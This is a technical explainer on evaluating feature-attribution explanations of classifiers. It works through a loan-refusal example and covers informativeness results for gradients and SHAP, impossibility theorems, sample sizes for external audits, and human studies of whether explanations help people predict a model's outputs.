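| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the explanations say about the model, and why the measure tests it |
| Inputs | How many, how they were chosen, and which kinds of case are missing |
| Number of features | The n that matches the use, with the area over all n as a supplement |
| Direction and scale | Whether high or low is good, and any rescaling, with its end points |
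| Weights | Whether inputs or groups count equally, and why |
| Floor | The score of random importances on the same inputs, overall and by group |
| Spread | A low percentile or the share of poor explanations, next to the mean |
| Groups | Separate scores for close calls, rare classes and protected groups, with their sizes |
| Differences | Paired differences between explainers, with bootstrap intervals and the number of comparisons |
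| Repeated runs | The variation from the explainer, the measure and the model's training |
| Withheld cases | How many, and from which groups |
| Tests of the measure | Its response to minor and disruptive changes |

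## What a high-scoring explanation tells you about the classifier

Suppose the lender reports the exact gradient of the refusal score at the refused applicant, (2, 2.5, −1). The gradient describes the score at that single input, but the applicant will probably read it as advice that less debt would lower the score, which is a claim about the model's output for somebody with different debt.

### Two models with the same gradient

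Let d be the distance between an input and the refused applicant, (2, 1, −1), and define another score:

t = s − 100·d²

At the applicant, d is 0 and the slope of d² is also 0. Both scores therefore equal 3 there and have the gradient (2, 2.5, −1), but they differ everywhere else. One more unit of debt raises s to 5 but lowers t to −95. A lender using t would approve everyone more than 0.2 units from the applicant.

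We can tell which model the lender uses from a quality score, but not from the gradient alone, which is a correct explanation of both. With Gaussian noise of 0.2, the gradient's infidelity is 0.0016 for s and 240 for t, because the tester queries the model at points away from the applicant.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues define an explanation as informative if it excludes some behaviour that the prediction alone left possible. The definition has five steps:

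1. Start with a class F of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep the models in F that give the same output as the real model for the explained input. Call them F_predict.
3. From these, keep the models that would also get the same explanation. Call them F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample of n other inputs. List every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict can produce on the sample, and do the same for F_explain.
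5. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the choice of sample, the list for F_explain lacks a combination that F_predict can produce.

An explanation that only repeated the applicant's score would be perfectly faithful but uninformative, because F_explain would equal F_predict. An explanation that excludes a few models can also be uninformative. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero except at its splits, so a gradient of zero excludes trees that split exactly at the applicant's values. But shifting such a split very slightly gives a tree with the same predictions for the whole sample, so every combination of outputs remains possible.

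How much a reader can learn from the gradient depends on what they already know about the model. If they know it is linear, they can work out all its other predictions from the applicant's score and gradient, but if they know only that it is very close to linear, the gradient is uninformative, because tiny fluctuations in the model's output can have any slope.

Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Given any differentiable model g that gives the applicant a score of 3, and any finite sample of other people, we can build a differentiable model that has the real model's score and gradient at the applicant but g's predictions for everyone in the sample. With continuous features, nobody in the sample has exactly the applicant's values, so some small ball around the applicant contains none of them. The new model equals the real model inside a ball half as wide,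 equals g outside the larger ball, and changes smoothly from one to the other in between. Because g could be any such model, knowing the gradient doesn't narrow down the predictions for the sample.

Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's slope changes. Limiting only how steep the model can be isn't enough, because the slope can still change abruptly. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the straight-line prediction for an input at distance d is wrong by at most βd²/2.

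The loan model has β = 1. An applicant who knew this could work out that half a unit less debt would give a score between 1.875 and 2.125, so the loan would still be refused. Two units less would give a score between −3 and 1, so the decision could go either way. For t, β is 201, and even the prediction for half a unit could be wrong by 25 points. Günther and colleagues show that, for models with bounded slopes, a gradient is informative if the lender also reports a radius around the applicant and a value of β that holds within it, even if that value doesn't hold elsewhere.

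The marginal version of SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses mixtures of the applicant and other people. Its values depend only on the model's average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. With continuous features, nobody in a random sample shares a value exactly. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a leaf so small that no input in it shares a value with the applicant. The tree can then give these people any predictions without changing the SHAP values.

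A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so SHAP eventually becomes informative as the sample grows. This limit can be very weak in practice, because the proof uses samples about as large as the number of leaves, which can be over a million at a depth of 20. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 600.

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, since any finite number of gradients or SHAP vectors remains uninformative for these unrestricted classes.

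The definition is strict, however, because it requires certainty. The explainer Anchors returns a rule and the share of people it covers who get the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that, for trees of unlimited depth, this explanation is informative if and only if the share is 100 percent. Yet a rule that is right for 99 percent of the people it covers would be very useful for predicting the decision for the next person it covers. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. A good average quality score similarly supports probable, but not certain, conclusions about inputs like those tested.

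### What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients leave open

Suppose the lender replaces the loan model's income term, −I, with a term that equals 2 + I for incomes up to −0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at the average income and stays at 0 above it. The applicant's income still adds 1 to the refusal score relative to the average income, so the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are still (3, 1.5, 1). But raising the applicant's income from −1 to −0.6 now raises the score by 0.4 instead of lowering it by 0.4.

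Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their question is how the output behaves when feature j stays within a distance δ of its current value xⱼ. The theorem has three conditions:

- The explainer is complete, so the importances add up to the output minus its average over the reference data. It is also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the importance that its own function would get alone.
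- Feature j can take every value in some interval extending beyond xⱼ ± δ on both sides. The reference data have a positive probability of falling inside this interval but outside xⱼ ± δ.
- The class of possible models includes every function that has the behaviour in question within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and is piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models don't. Now take any two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for guessing between them from the importance vector. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct guess over all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest probability over all models with the other. Then

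specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof constructs a model with any chosen combination of behaviour near the input and feature importance. This works because completeness ties the importance to the model's average output over the reference data, and changing the model far from the input can give that average any value.

The theorem limits what we can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both of which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to summarize it as a proof that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

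The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, but a feature's importance can have the opposite sign to the model's slope even in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the input x = 1, and reference data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The importance is then a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 percent of the time.

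The experiments used ten neural networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of how the output responds to a small change in one feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but not on images.

Part of this result probably comes from confusing contributions with slopes. The experiment used the sign of a feature's importance to guess whether raising the feature would raise the output. That sign can be the opposite of the slope's when the feature is below its reference, as with the applicant's income. This would also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the reference, since no feature can then be below its reference. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible way of using the vector.

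Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model to answer it. For example, an engineer might ask whether a feature affects the output at all as it increases by up to δ. The test draws n values at random from that range and checks whether the output changes. It never gives a false alarm. If the slope is at most L and the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting this is

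1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92 percent of the time. If ten features can vary together, detecting it 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. One query is enough to answer some questions, such as whether an average payment record would have changed the loan decision.

### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants usually can't query the lender's model, but a consumer group could collect many applicants' data, decisions and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many applicants the group would need to audit the explanations. They treat an explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple classifier and the model disagree.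 The group wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

The answer depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. The required number of applicants grows roughly as 1/λ. With too few, any auditing method is wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explainer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a sufficient number is of the order of

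1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold γ and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the estimated share. The difficulty is that the group needs to see several people in the same region. If a region contains one in 10,000 applicants, the group needs 200,000 applicants to expect 20 of them there.

Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the classifier puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−N) of the population, where N is the number of features. That limit is one person in 9 with three features, one in 19,683 with ten, and one in 69 trillion with thirty. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think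 Anchors can give checkable explanations for tabular data with few features.

SHAP falls outside their framework because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier to check. The consumer group could still compute AXE from the same records, but this would test only whether the top-ranked features predict the decisions.

They conclude that reliable auditing needs more access to the model. An auditor who can query it can generate inputs inside a region instead of waiting for applicants to fall there. If the auditor can generate realistic applicants, about 400 queries would be enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points, however small the region. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out explanations that mislead in some other way.

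### How much the worst case matters

Real models may be smoother than the ones in these proofs. Few lenders would deploy anything like t, and gradients have succeeded on some tabular tasks, where Bilodeau and colleagues suspect the models were simple. But the applicant can't assume that the lender's model is smooth, and high accuracy on past data doesn't prove it. Somebody with access to the model has to check and report the limit.

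Explanations can also suggest what to test, even if they prove nothing by themselves. With 30 features, an engineer looking for joint effects could test 435 pairs or 4,060 triples by replacing their values with averages. Testing only the five features ranked highest by importance leaves 10 pairs and 10 triples. A feature wrongly ranked near the top adds a few unnecessary queries, but the engineer would miss any joint effects involving a feature wrongly ranked near the bottom. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a heuristic for exploring data and finding bugs, but object to relying on uninformative ones in high-risk decisions.

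### Do explanations help people predict the classifier?

People may learn something useful from an explanation without being able to prove it. Researchers test whether they have learned something by asking them to predict the classifier's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

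In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students, using census records and movie reviews. The students predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, so knowing the true answer didn't help. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses for five kinds of explanation.

On the census records, students' accuracy averaged about 71 percent before they saw explanations, and LIME raised it by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 20. On movie reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1 point. No other explainer clearly improved accuracy on either dataset when the two tests were combined. LIME's result is encouraging for tabular data but fragile, because its p-value of 0.014 was the lowest of ten comparisons, each with only a handful of participants.

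*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study of image classifiers that recruited 1,150 people. Participants learned from 15 images in three sessions, with each person seeing explanations from one of six explainers, an irrelevant heatmap or no explanation. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images without explanations.

When the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, participants' accuracy in the last session was 63 percent without explanations and 84 percent with Grad-CAM, the best explainer. When the task was to separate two plant families, their accuracy was 79 percent without explanations and 86 percent with SmoothGrad. No explainer helped significantly with two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what matters there, which is a problem when both classes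 look alike.

Deletion scores didn't predict which explainers helped people, and the relationship may even have been negative. This is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't help people, because the explainers also differed in how complicated their heatmaps looked.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying only correctness. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had supposedly classified by whether a peak or a valley was hidden among similar random movements. A heatmap was meant to highlight the part of the curve that decided the class, and its overlap with the true location was 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 training curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more with the heatmap but no feedback. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

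| Overlap | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap from 100 to 85 percent had an inconclusive effect on accuracy, with an interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 percent overlap, but reducing the overlap further to 55 percent made little difference. The averages don't show how much participants varied. With perfect heatmaps, some did very well while others scored near chance. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody scored above 75 percent.

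This suggests that improving a poor explanation may not help people until it becomes fairly accurate, and that many won't benefit even then. The numbers may not apply to loan decisions, because the heatmaps had no signs and participants had to work out the rule from unlabelled curves, whereas a loan applicant sees named features.

Asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't replace these tests. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings predicted their accuracy. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

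Recent studies apply the same tests to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature importances put into words with the reasons a model writes for its own answers. The model's own reasons were substantially more helpful for predicting its answers to changed inputs. Some researchers let a language model predict in place of a person, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can do so without using the explanation. Comparing the predicting model's accuracy with and without the explanation would show how much the explanation helps.
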